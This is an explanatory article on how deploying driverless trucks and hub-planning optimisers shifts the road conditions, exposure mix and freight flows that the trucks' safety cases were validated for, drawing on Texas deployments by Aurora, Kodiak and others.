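# When driverless trucks and logistics AI change the conditions they were tested for

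## What does it mean to validate a driverless truck for an operating domain?

A driverless truck is a heavy goods vehicle in which an automated driving system performs the whole driving task. The system consists of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), software that interprets their signals and plans a path, and controls for steering and braking. In the United States, such trucks have carried paying freight on a public interstate since 2025. Validating a truck means gathering enough evidence that it drives acceptably safely in a stated set of conditions. No developer validates a truck for roads in general, and most of the evidence dates from before the fleet is large.

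A large fleet of driverless trucks can change the conditions it was tested for. Carriers move their yards, shippers shift goods toward roads the trucks can use, tires wear the pavement in different places, and other motorists get used to driverless trucks. Software that plans loads and departure times can also change these conditions. The trucks then operate in conditions that their deployment helped create, which the earlier evidence may describe poorly.

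### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale of driving automation that most companies and regulators use. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. At Level 2, the vehicle steers and brakes while a human watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system performs the whole driving task without a human ready to take over, but only within limits set by its developer. When it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked on the shoulder. Level 5 removes the developer's limits, and no truck now in service is at that level.

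The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of road, weather, speed, time-of-day and traffic conditions for which the developer designed the system. Under a United Nations framework document, manufacturers should state at least the road types, geographic area, speed range and environmental conditions, including day and night.

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh-based developer, defined such a domain for the first driverless highway service. It covered highways in Arizona, New Mexico and Texas with posted limits from 25 to 75 mph, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*. Aurora later announced driverless night runs in *The road never sleeps*. Early in 2026 it added operations in rain, fog and heavy wind, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Aurora Adds 1,000-Mile Driverless Run from Fort Worth to Phoenix* (2026).

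| Condition | At launch in spring 2025 | Added by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Road class | Highways | Supervised runs to some customers' sites |
| Speed limit | 25 to 75 mph | |
| Region | Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, with driverless service only between Dallas and Houston | Driverless service to Fort Worth, El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo |
| Light | Day | Night |
| Weather | Fair | Rain, fog and heavy wind |

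A narrow domain costs money because a truck that waits out a storm earns nothing. Aurora told Heavy Duty Trucking that weather had limited its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time in 2025. Developers therefore have a strong reason to widen the domain as soon as they can defend doing so.

### The safety case

Engineers validate a driverless truck by building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the process. Engineers start from a description of the system and its environment, which together define the ODD, and derive safety requirements for the whole vehicle. They then work out how each component, such as the pedestrian detector, could contribute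 to a hazard, and set requirements for it. Tests provide evidence that each component meets its requirements. Engineers must get the safety case approved before deployment and maintain it for as long as the system runs, because they can't assume that its guarantees hold outside the ODD.

A simple calculation shows how closely a requirement depends on the domain. Suppose a loaded truck brakes at 3 meters per second squared. From 75 mph it needs about 187 meters to stop, not counting the time the system takes to react; from 65 mph it needs about 141. If rain cuts the braking to 2 meters per second squared, the distance from 75 mph grows to about 281 meters. A detector that reliably picks out a stalled car at 200 meters would therefore support the claim "the truck can stop in time" on a dry road and fail to support it on a wet one, with no change to the detector at all. (The braking figures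 are only illustrative.)

Developers write safety cases for particular places. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Aurora committed before its launch to completing its safety case for the Dallas-to-Houston route, although its written ODD covered three states. The company's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) discusses the ODD under the heading "Ensure Proficiency" and covers failing safely and continuous improvement in separate chapters. Kodiak AI, a Californian competitor, uses one driving system everywhere but writes a separate safety case for each operating environment. Kodiak AI (2026) also publishes a running score for the share of claims and evidence in its highway case that are materially complete, which was 84 percent in February 2026, 91 percent in July and 93 percent at the end of August. The score measures how much paperwork and testing is done, not the probability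 that the truck is safe, and the last 7 percent could well be the hardest to complete.

Who should judge the argument is disputed. In early 2025, Government Technology quoted a critic who asked whether companies that stand to profit should decide that their own trucks are safe. Edge Case, an outside reviewer, has since examined Aurora's case and found it "well-structured" and "actively maintained", but the public learned of this finding through Aurora (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

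### A boundary and an average

An ODD specifies the conditions in which a truck is permitted to operate, but not how often those conditions occur. A domain of "highways with limits from 25 to 75 mph" covers both a truck that drives 99 percent of its miles at the top of that range and one that drives a third of its miles on slow access roads between the interstate and a warehouse.

A test result such as "so many incidents per million miles" is something else. It is an average over the exposure distribution, meaning how often the fleet actually meets each condition inside its ODD, in miles or hours. Write w(c) for the share of miles in condition c and r(c) for the rate of incidents per mile in that condition. The overall rate is then

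R = Σ w(c) · r(c),

the sum running over all the conditions in the domain. The ODD fixes which conditions appear in the sum. It leaves the weights open.

Invented numbers show what follows from that:

| Condition | Incidents per million miles | Share of miles in testing | Share of miles later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open highway | 0.5 | 96% | 86% |
| Work zones | 5 | 3% | 6% |
| Slow access roads | 10 | 1% | 8% |

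In testing the fleet averages 0.73 incidents per million miles. Later it averages 1.53, more than double. The software is the same, the rate in each condition is the same, and no truck has left its ODD. The test result has simply gone out of date. (It could as easily have erred the other way, had the fleet moved toward the open highway.)

A safety case should be built condition by condition rather than on one overall average, because a truck that is acceptably safe in every condition taken singly is acceptably safe in any mixture of them. But there may be little evidence for the rare conditions. By January 2026 Aurora had logged more than 250,000 driverless miles with no collision that it attributed to its system. When no such collision has happened in n miles, and collisions come independently at a steady rate, the 95 percent upper limit on that rate is about 3/n. For all of Aurora's miles,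 this gives at most 12 collisions per million miles. For a condition that made up 1 percent of them, or 2,500 miles, the limit is 1,200 per million, so the road record alone can rule out very little. Developers supplement it with simulation and closed-track tests, and the safety claim for the rare condition is then only as reliable as the simulator.

Machine learning gives another reason to care about the weights. Hodge and colleagues draw the ODD as a region of the world and the learned model as an imperfect copy of that region. The copy leaves out parts of the ODD that had too few examples in the training data, such as a traffic sign so rare that the model never learned it properly. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe, by contrast, is outside the ODD altogether. A gap in the copy does little harm while trucks seldom pass the rare sign, but it matters a great deal if the fleet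 starts using a road where that sign stands at every junction.

### How conditions shift

Statisticians distinguish two ways data can drift from what a model was trained on. In one, called covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between input and outcome, p(y|x), stays the same. Here x is everything the truck senses about a situation, and y is the outcome that goes with it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The causes they list include heavier rain or fog than designers expected and vehicle faults, such as a worn sensor mounting that lets a camera vibrate.

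In a concept shift, the same input starts to lead to different outcomes. For example, when a car with its turn signal on draws level with a truck that has a 30-meter gap ahead of it, perhaps one driver in ten cuts in. If local drivers learn that driverless trucks always brake and never honk, that may rise to three in ten. The sensor data would be the same, but a prediction that used to be right would now underestimate how often drivers cut in.

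In the sum above, a covariate shift changes the weights w(c), and a concept shift changes the rates r(c). If only the weights have changed, an engineer can take the old results for each condition and average them again with the new shares. If the rates have changed, the old results for individual conditions are wrong, and the engineer needs new observations. In practice, the line between the two kinds of shift depends on how finely the conditions are divided. If "rain" is a single category and the fleet moves from drizzle to cloudbursts, the change looks like a new rate for rain. If drizzle and cloudbursts were separate categories, the same change would appear as new weights.

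Shifts also differ in their cause. An exogenous shift would have happened without the system. If the state rebuilds a stretch of Interstate 45, every vehicle on it meets more lane closures, whether a person or software is driving. An endogenous shift results from the system's own deployment, as on Aurora's lane of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off duty, so a driver working alone has to break the trip. A driverless truck does not stop for rest. At an average of 60 mph it needs almost 17 hours, longer than the longest summer day in Texas, so every nonstop trip includes some darkness. Removing the driver has changed the mix of day and night driving on that lane, but the change stays within the validated operating domain because Aurora had already validated night driving.

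Both examples are covariate shifts, but concept shifts can also be endogenous or exogenous. The drivers who learn to cut in front of the trucks produce an endogenous concept shift. A state that newly allows motorcycles to pass between lanes of stopped cars produces an exogenous one, because a motorcyclist behind a queue will now behave differently.

The cause of a shift determines how long a new measurement remains valid. After an exogenous shift, an operator can measure the new conditions and rely on the results until the world changes again. An endogenous shift depends on the fleet, so measurements taken with 25 trucks may not hold for 200, and a software update made in response to the new conditions may change those conditions again. An endogenous shift is also harder to recognize because highway traffic changes every year for many reasons. Measuring the fleet's effect requires an estimate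 of what traffic would have been like without it.

A drift in exposure differs from a deliberate widening of the ODD because no software release marks the change. When Aurora added rain to its ODD, it did so openly, with a release and a validation to go with it. Kodiak's director of safety, Frank Fratrik, counts "continual validation that the assumptions behind our safety argument continue to hold" among the company's duties, which is right if conditions can change unannounced.

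### Where driverless trucking stands in late 2026

The fleets are still small, and a truck described as "driverless" may have nobody aboard or an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, at first with nobody in them, Dallas Innovates reported. Within weeks, the trucks' manufacturer, Paccar, asked for a person back in the cab, and Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora told Heavy Duty Trucking that the request was not prompted by a safety or technical problem. It said the observer monitored the trip and could help in a breakdown but did not touch the controls.

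The observers stayed for about a year. According to Lockridge, the system had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Given these dates, an observer must have been aboard for most of them. This matters little for judging the software, provided the observers really did nothing. The miles are weaker evidence of how other motorists behave around a driverless truck, because those motorists saw a person in the driver's seat and may act differently when it is empty.

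On July 22, 2026, Aurora launched its second generation of trucks, International LT tractors that the engineering firm Roush fits with sensors and computers. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) describes them as needing no human in the cab, though a roadside-assistance specialist may ride in the back on longer routes. They started on the Dallas–Houston route. By then, Aurora's network connected five city pairs, which the company counts as ten routes.

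A week later the chief executive, Chris Urmson, told analysts that 25 trucks were in operation, a handful of them the new Internationals, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). He expected 20 to 25 Internationals by the end of September and "a couple of hundred" trucks by the end of the year, when Roush was to reach a rate of 20 trucks a week. Even at that rate, going from 25 trucks to 200 would take almost nine weeks, so the plan leaves little room for delay. The carrier Hirschbach has signed a non-binding agreement for 500 more, with deliveries to start in 2027.

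Kodiak has more trucks running with nobody inside, but in a different domain. At the end of June 2026 it had 35 in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas and New Mexico, up from 10 in September 2025, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Its highway trucks still carry a person. In late September, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that Kodiak's trucks were completing the Interstate 45 run without the safety observer taking control, and that the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. On December 1 Kodiak was still approaching its first driverless highway run, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026). Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026) reported that in August Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test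 autonomous trucks. Kodiak hauls produce there between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel.

Truck makers differ on when to remove the driver. Volvo's autonomous division plans driverless operations with factory-built tractors in the first quarter of 2027, while Paccar said in July 2026 that it did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. Among the other developers, Gatik already runs driverless medium-duty trucks on shorter trips between businesses, PlusAI aims to launch factory-built autonomous trucks in 2027, and Waabi is waiting for Volvo's tractor to be ready. Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment* found early in 2026 that most of the industry now wants its trucks to drive all the way to customers' docks instead of stopping at yards beside the highway.

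## How does moving the hubs change what the trucks must handle?

The start and end points of a driverless truck's trip determine most of what it encounters off the highway. Developers first planned to put both points in yards beside the interstate. During 2025 and 2026, most turned instead to customers' docks, which are usually farther from the interstate, on streets with more junctions and more people.

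### The transfer hub model

A transfer hub is a yard near a highway where trailers pass between driverless and human-driven trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Uber Outlines Autonomous-Truck Hub-to-Hub Freight Model* (2022) describes how Uber Freight, Uber's logistics arm, planned to use these hubs. A driver collects a loaded trailer from the shipper and takes it to a hub (the "first mile", whatever the distance). A driverless tractor then hauls the trailer along the highway to a second hub (the "middle mile"), where another driver hooks it up and delivers it to the receiver (the "last mile"). The plan relies on drop-and-hook, in which a driver leaves one trailer and takes another instead of waiting while workers load or unload.

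The model limits what the software must handle, because the tractor drives the same short stretch between ramp and yard on every trip, and the developer can pick a yard where that stretch is easy. But every load then needs two trailer swaps and two local hauls. A long trip spreads those costs over more miles, so Uber Freight expected the model to work best on long hauls. From past carrier prices, it estimated that everyone involved would benefit on 80 percent of its lanes if the middle mile cost $1 per mile, but on only 40 percent at $2.

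### How an optimizer places the hubs

*Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, calculates what a national network of such hubs could save. It uses data on 6,842 full truckloads from four weeks of October 2019, with an average distance of 242 miles. The data came from Ryder, a large American logistics company that partly funded the research. The team kept only orders where the truck drove home empty because Ryder had found no return load.

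Each load can travel in one of two ways. A human-driven truck can take it straight from origin o to destination d, at a cost equal to the distance there and back. Or it can pass through an origin hub h₁ and a destination hub h₂, at a cost of

c(o,h₁)/(1 − β) + (1 − α) · c(h₁,h₂) + c(h₂,d)/(1 − β).

Here c is road distance, α is the discount on a driverless mile for the labor it saves, and β is the share of local mileage that runs empty. With α and β both set at 25 percent, a driverless mile counts as 0.75 of an ordinary mile and a loaded local mile as 1.33. Empty driverless miles between loads get the same discount. A solver then minimizes the total by selecting which loads go through the hubs and the order in which each driverless truck carries them.

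With 100 hubs, 100 driverless trucks and a 25 percent discount, 4,828 of the loads went through the hubs and the total cost fell by 25.2 percent. About half of that saving came from a 13 percent drop in total distance. A driverless truck does not have to return to a home base, so it can go straight from one delivery to the nearest useful pickup. Across the baseline fleet sizes and discounts, savings ranged from 20 percent with 50 trucks to 37 percent with 250 trucks and a 40 percent discount. Freight that already has return loads would probably save less, because these orders were more wasteful to start with.

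The savings also depend on the number of hubs. With 50 hubs, the network still cost at least 19.7 percent less than Ryder's current system. With 200, it saved more than with 100, mainly because the human drivers' legs were shorter. A planner trying to save more money would therefore keep adding hubs closer to customers, until there was one at every customer's gate.

To place the hubs, Lee and colleagues grouped the origins and destinations into clusters by location, took the center of each cluster, and moved it to the nearest existing truck stop in a straight line. They then gave each load the pair of hubs with the lowest value of

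c(o,h₁) + (1 − γ) · c(h₁,h₂) + c(h₂,d),

where γ is again a discount for driverless miles, set at 40 percent. Only distances enter this sum. Yet choosing a truck stop also fixes the exit ramp, the access road and every junction between the two, as an invented case shows:

| | Hub A | Hub B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven first leg | 20 miles | 24 miles |
| Driverless leg | 230 miles | 222 miles |
| Human-driven last leg | 20 miles | 20 miles |
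| Value at a 40% discount | 178.0 | 177.2 |
| Value at a 60% discount | 132.0 | 132.8 |
| Road from ramp to yard | 0.3 miles, one traffic light | 2 miles, five traffic lights and a rail crossing |

At a 40 percent discount on driverless miles, hub B is cheaper than hub A by less than the cost of one mile, but choosing it sends the trucks through five traffic lights and a rail crossing that nobody considered. Above 50 percent, hub A is cheaper. A growing fleet can therefore change which ramp the trucks use if it makes driverless miles cheaper. A large new customer can do the same by shifting the center of a cluster toward a different truck stop.

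In practice the danger is smaller than it looks from the table, because truck stops tend to be close to highways, which is why Lee and colleagues chose them. Their method also works with any cost that can be summed along a route. Before running the solver, an operator could add a penalty for each unprotected left turn or exclude yards with bad access. This works only if the network planners talk to the people who maintain the safety case.

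The sum also leaves out the cost of running the hubs. Lee, Boonbandansook and colleagues (2023) studied the same network in a companion paper, *Constraint Programming to Improve Hub Utilization in Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, and counted how many trucks each hub must be able to load or unload at once. By shifting some start times, mostly by no more than half an hour, they cut the total by 42 percent. They estimated that this would save $15.2 million a year if each loading place needs a mechanic around the clock. By the same arithmetic, the remaining places would cost about $21 million a year. The 25.2 percent saving on driving is worth about $22 million at the $1.25 per kilometer that the team uses as an example. Staffing the hubs would therefore cost nearly as much as the driverless trucks save, though the staffing assumption may well be too pessimistic.

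### The turn to customers' docks

Robert Brown of Bot Auto, a startup that hauls freight with its own self-driving trucks, made much the same complaint to Transport Topics early in 2026. Brown argued that the short hauls at each end use up the profit margin and that little freight runs from hub to hub. Chris Urmson of Aurora objected to coupling and uncoupling trailers, because carriers want to handle a load as few times as possible, and said that customers want delivery to their own sites. Andrew Culhane of Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, said that customers want freight to move much as it does today.

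Lior Ron, the chief operating officer of the developer Waabi, called the hub model "crutches for autonomy". In 2022 he ran Uber Freight, which was then promoting hubs as the practical way to start. Daimler has also shifted its position. Lee and colleagues quote the head of its autonomous technology group as "laser focused" on hub-to-hub highway driving. People who sell direct-to-customer operation have an interest in calling it superior, but their cost argument agrees with the staffing figures above.

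Kodiak may be an exception. Its founder spoke in October 2026 about prioritizing highway applications, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). But Kodiak's driverless trucks work in an oil region, so this could mean prioritizing highways over lease roads rather than hubs over docks.

Aurora has been slower than it planned to send driverless trucks to customer sites. Its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) said driverless service to the first sites would start in early 2026, but the deliveries that began that winter were supervised. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists three: loads for the berry company Driscoll's between Dallas and Laredo, sand for Detmar Logistics between Midland and a mine at Monahans in West Texas, and freight from a carrier's Phoenix facility. In May, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company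 was still preparing three customers' sites for driverless service, including driving inside their yards. It nevertheless expected most of its 2026 revenue to come from trips between customer facilities. That revenue can include supervised loads, so the expectation does not show how much freight will reach a dock without a driver.

### Which conditions change

When the end of the trip moves from a hub to a dock, several elements of the ODD change together.

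| Element | Hub to hub | Direct to customer |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | A few, the same on every trip | Many, including unprotected turns and unfamiliar signal layouts |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Rare | Common on some streets and in yards |
| Reversing | The operator can design the yard to avoid most of it | Often necessary, in tight spaces |
| Docks | None | Different at each site, with forklifts and people on foot |
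| Trailer swaps | Two per load, in a controlled yard | Fewer, but in the customer's yard |

*Waabi unlocks direct-to-customer model with surface street driving capabilities* (Urtasun and Ron, 2025), co-written by Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, calls surface streets "far more complex" than highways. It gives a similar list of difficulties: erratic pedestrians and cyclists, unprotected turns with poor visibility, and tight maneuvers in loading zones. It also says that tractor-trailers drive more than 40 percent of their miles on surface streets. That category includes principal arterials, many of them wide and fast, so not all of those miles are slow driving on shopping streets.

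The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. A hub-to-hub truck changes trailers twice per load, and each new trailer may have worn brakes or a broken light. Lee and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for loading or unloading the driverless truck at a hub and found that even two hours, enough for a thorough inspection, would cost little. A truck that keeps its trailer from dock to dock avoids the swaps but loses the chance for trained staff to inspect the trailer midway.

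An unprotected left turn shows why a junction is harder for a truck than for a car. The truck must cross the oncoming lanes without a green arrow to hold back traffic. If it has to travel 50 meters for the trailer to clear those lanes, and accelerates from rest at 0.5 meters per second squared, the turn takes about 14 seconds. A car approaching at 45 mph covers about 285 meters in that time, so the truck needs a clear view at least that far down the road. That is farther than the 187 meters it needed to stop from 75 mph on a dry highway in the earlier example. A parked van or the corner of a building can hide the car, even though the sensors have enough range (Aurora gives one kilometer for its newest lidar).

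### From 0.8 percent to 6.25 percent

The change in mileage looks small at first. Take a trip with 240 highway miles, and suppose that trucks average 60 mph on the highway and 20 mph on local streets, with three junctions to each local mile. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Hubs 1 mile from the highway | Docks 8 miles from the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Local miles per trip | 2 | 16 |
| Total miles per trip | 242 | 256 |
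| Local share of miles | 0.8% | 6.25% |
| Local share of driving time | 2.4% | 16.7% |
| Local junctions per trip | 6 | 48 |

The truck still drives almost 94 percent of its miles on the highway, so an annual report could fairly call it a highway truck. But it now spends a sixth of its driving time on local streets and crosses eight times as many local junctions as before. A fleet of 200 trucks, each making one such trip a day, would cross 9,600 local junctions daily instead of 1,200. The effect on the overall incident rate depends on the rate in each condition, which is a problem for evaluation.

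A smaller move is easier to miss. If the operator moves both hubs from one mile to three miles from the highway, the share of the route on local streets triples to 2.4 percent. If the ODD already includes such streets, this change happens without a software release to flag it.

Actual routes fall on both sides of the invented ones in their share of miles off the highway. Aurora describes 7 miles of driving to and from the highway in Houston, which is roughly 3 percent of a trip of about 240 miles, before counting anything at the Dallas end. So even between yards the share can be well above 0.8 percent. Aurora reports that Detmar's sand route is 60 miles long with 80 percent of it on Interstate 20, which leaves 12 miles, or 20 percent, on surface streets. Aurora planned to run that route for more than 20 hours a day.

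Some of the legs that human drivers now cover are much longer than eight miles. In the Georgia Tech network with 100 trucks, the figures imply an average of about 42 loaded miles between customer and hub at each end. A good part of that must be highway, so a driverless truck that took over the whole trip would gain highway miles along with the local ones. Because the distance from dock to hub doesn't show the new mix of highway and local miles, an operator has to measure the streets on each route.

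### Does a learned driver generalize?

Developers reply that a system trained on data acquires general driving skill and does not need a separate solution for each road. "You are solving an AI problem," Ron told Transport Topics, "not a hand-curated, road-by-road problem." Urtasun and Ron wrote that Waabi's system became "feature complete" on highways and surface streets in the first quarter of 2025, meaning that every function needed to remove the driver had been implemented. A developer still has to show that each function works reliably enough.

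The best public evidence for the reply comes from highways. Aurora says it validated driverless operation between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of its first supervised runs there. The route is more than 400 miles long and passes through Waco, Austin and San Antonio. A system that needed a hand-built solution for every road could hardly have been ready that quickly. New roads also need less preparation than they used to. Aurora (2026) reports that after a single manual drive, its software can generate parts of the detailed map with little or no human help.

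Aurora, however, attributes this speed partly to the "self-similarity" of the interstate system, as well as to its software's skill. Federal standards make one interstate look much like another. No such standard makes sand mine gates and grocery warehouses alike, so quick transfer from Houston to Laredo is weak evidence of how the trucks would handle either one. Aurora also issued separate software releases to validate night driving and the runs to El Paso, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). In May 2026 it was still validating heavier rain and the full range of complex construction zones on its highway routes. Kodiak likewise has separate safety cases for highway and oil-field driving. Learning may still transfer, but the developers themselves do not treat transfer as a substitute for validation.

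Urmson's reply is that highways already contain urban events. He told the CES trade show in January 2026 that "all of the weird stuff that happens in a city" also happens on the freeway, only less often and with far more kinetic energy. Aurora's trucks sometimes encounter people running across lanes of 60 mph traffic. Kodiak's Andreas Wendel likewise said in a Q&A published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that highways are much more structured than city streets, but that pedestrians do appear on them.

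That is a good argument for giving a highway truck a pedestrian detector. It is weaker support for the claim that highway miles prepare a truck for streets, because the truck meets people less often on highways. Suppose a truck meets a person in the roadway once in 10,000 highway miles and once in 10 local miles. It would meet 25 people in 250,000 highway miles, and about as many in 16 trips with 16 local miles each. The encounters also differ in kind. Someone sprinting across an interstate is mostly an obstacle to brake for or steer around. Someone at the edge of a loading yard may be waiting for the truck to pass, waving it in, or looking at a phone, and the software has to predict which.

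Separate results for highways and surface streets would test the reply directly. Aurora reported more than 370,000 driverless miles by April 2026 with no collision that it attributed to its system, but did not separate highway miles from street miles. If 3 percent were on surface streets, as the Houston figure suggests, the record includes about 11,000 street miles. By the rule used earlier, 11,000 miles without a collision can rule out only rates above about 270 collisions per million miles. Most of those miles would also come from repeated trips on the same few streets. They may show that a truck can handle a street it has driven many times, but Waabi claims more than that, and a network of customers' docks requires more.

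### Moved routes and predicted warehouses

So far, companies have changed where the routes end without moving any buildings. Aurora's supervised trucks now go to a mine and to customers' facilities as well as to its own terminals. WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Volvo and Waabi began carrying freight between the two cities for customers of the logistics company Warp. These changes are endogenous, since the trucks meet the new streets only because somebody decided to deploy them there. A developer can also make them quickly, opening a route within a season after a mapping drive and a few weeks of supervised runs.

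The claim that driverless trucks will change where warehouses are located is a forecast dating back to at least 2017. Larco (2017), in *Warehousing*, expected trucks that travel quickly at all hours to continue the trend toward very large distribution centers in suburban and rural areas, with local drivers covering the last miles until the trucks could handle city streets. Xiao, Xu and Saphores (2026), in *E-shopping meets electrified self-driving*, found that as driverless freight gets cheaper and online shopping grows, warehousing consolidates and distribution centers become both larger and more numerous. Mileage from short hauls (drayage) falls, but delivery mileage rises by more, so total truck mileage increases. The project explored scenarios for California up to 2045, according to ITS-Irvine's *E-shopping Meets Electrified Self-Driving*. The result reflects both cheaper trucking and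 more online shopping, so it doesn't isolate the effect of driverless trucks.

Companies weigh rent against trucking costs when they choose a warehouse site. Suppose a warehouse receives 40 loads a day, 300 days a year, and a site 30 miles farther out would save $600,000 a year in rent. At $2 per mile, the extra distance would cost $720,000 a year, so the company doesn't move. If driverless trucks cut the cost per mile by 40 percent, the extra distance would cost $432,000, and moving would save $168,000 a year. These figures are invented too, and they ignore empty return trips and the longer drive to the final customer. After the move, the trucks must handle the new site's access road and junctions, and in time the traffic of everyone who works there.

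With a few dozen driverless trucks on the road, no company has much reason yet to move a building for them, and changing an existing one is cheaper. Barrineau (2022), in *Autonomous Trucking Holds Promise*, reported that the developer Hillwood planned separate entrances for driverless trucks, an inspection area, and sensors to guide the trucks to marked stopping and starting pads. This design would remove some of the reversing and most of the people on foot, making a dock somewhat like a hub. The architect Byron Pinckert, cited in the same article, expected warehouses to keep accommodating conventional trucks and human drivers throughout any transition. Driverless trucks that reach a customer's yard will therefore probably share it with both for some years.

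## How does driverless freight change which roads carry the traffic?

Companies choose the highways their trucks use as well as the docks, and several have chosen Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Aurora already runs driverless trucks there, and Kodiak plans to follow. Volvo hauls freight there with Waabi and plans driverless operations from 2027. Kodiak's 219-mile lane starts at its hub in Lancaster, Texas. The company told Heavy Duty Trucking that it had logged more than 3.5 million autonomous miles there since 2019, with safety drivers aboard. Volvo and Waabi take their loads straight to third-party facilities, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026).

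A second Texas corridor is gaining autonomous trucks in the same way. Aurora already runs to Laredo, on the Mexican border, and Kodiak began hauling freight autonomously between Dallas and Laredo with Charger USA in October 2026 (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*).

### Why the companies start in Texas

Volvo Trucks, on an undated page about its autonomous service, gives three reasons for starting in Texas: high freight volume, favorable weather and a law that allows autonomous trucks. Sasko Cuklev, who heads on-road work at Volvo's autonomous division, says the company starts with what customers want moved, then checks whether the technology and the rules permit it. He also cites "sunny weather most of the year", although the hours Aurora lost in 2025 suggest that bad weather is still a problem in Texas for trucks that can run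 only in fair conditions. The legal reason is easier to confirm, since California issued its first test permits only in August 2026.

The corridor is a fairly good place to collect evidence because it combines an easy road layout with difficult traffic. Fung (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, describes the stretch as flat and straight, but bumper-to-bumper on an ordinary day.

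Once a company has started on a corridor, it has reasons to stay. Volvo worked with its Texas dealers to set up service points along its first routes, and it needs staff there for inspections and breakdowns. The safety case for the route is also already written. Adding a second truck to the same route spreads these costs, while opening a new route adds a new set. Driverless traffic can therefore keep concentrating on the early routes for a while, even if freight elsewhere would pay better.

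Nobody has yet observed driverless trucks causing freight to shift from one road to another or from rail to road. The figures in the following studies come from models of a future in which driverless trucks are common, and the models give different predictions of where the traffic will go.

### From rail to road

*What Will Autonomous Trucking Do to U.S. Trade Flows?* (Huang and Kockelman, 2019) models trade among 3,109 American counties and 117 export zones. The calculation starts from foreign demand for American goods. Firms in each county buy inputs to make those goods, choosing suppliers by price, the size of the supplying county and the cost of transport. The model then assigns each shipment to rail or truck, and each truck shipment to a human-driven or driverless truck. Because purchases and prices affect each other, the model repeats the calculation until the trade flows settle.

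According to the paper's summary, if driverless trucks cut trucking costs by 25 percent, truck freight rises 11 percent and rail freight falls 4.8 percent, measured in ton-miles (one ton carried one mile). In the detailed results, however, those two figures are for driverless trucks that cost half as much as human-driven ones. With a 25 percent cut, truck freight rises about 9 percent and rail freight falls about 7 percent. In the half-cost case, trucks gain some 45 billion ton-miles a year and rail loses 19 billion, so more than half of the growth in truck freight comes from goods traveling farther rather than from goods leaving the railroad.

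Some of this growth comes from the form of the model. It scores the attractiveness of trucking as

V(truck) = θ · ln( e^(V(driverless)/θ) + e^(V(human)/θ) ),

where V is the attractiveness of each option to a shipper, and θ, a positive number, reflects how similar the two kinds of truck are. The sum in the brackets is always larger than either of its terms. Adding a second kind of truck therefore makes trucking look better even when the new kind costs more. The results show how much this matters. Introducing driverless trucks at a 25 percent discount adds 39 billion ton-miles to trucking, and doubling the discount to 50 percent adds only 6 billion more. A shipper with two real options is better off than a shipper with one, so the effect isn't wholly artificial, but it makes the 11 percent a poor guide to what a price cut alone would do.

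A later study limited to Texas found a smaller effect. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024), driverless trucks at half the cost would raise trucking's share of freight there from 57 to 61.2 percent and increase truck ton-miles by 6 percent.

### The overnight stop

Cost is only part of the advantage, since a driverless truck can also keep going while a human driver sleeps. Huang, Perrine and Kockelman (2024), in *Impacts of Automated Trucks on U.S. Freight Movements*, rebuilt the county model with newer freight data and added this time saving. They set the operating cost of a driverless truck at 60 percent of a human-driven one. For a trip of d miles at 45 mph, their human-driven truck takes

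t = d/45 + 14 · ⌊d/450⌋ hours,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The driver works for 10 hours, covers 450 miles and then stops for 14 hours. A driverless truck needs only the first term. On a 600-mile trip that means about 13 hours against 27, and on a 240-mile trip it means 5.3 hours for both.

Driverless trucks that are cheaper and also skip the overnight stop carry up to 11 percent more freight by value than ones that are only cheaper. The gain is largest on trips of 500 to 750 miles, where the truck saves its first whole night, and falls to about 6 percent beyond 1,500 miles. When the effect of the lower cost is included, domestic ton-miles rise by about two thirds on trips of 500 to 750 miles and by a similar amount on trips of 1,000 to 1,500 miles, but by only 11 to 13 percent on trips of 100 to 500 miles.

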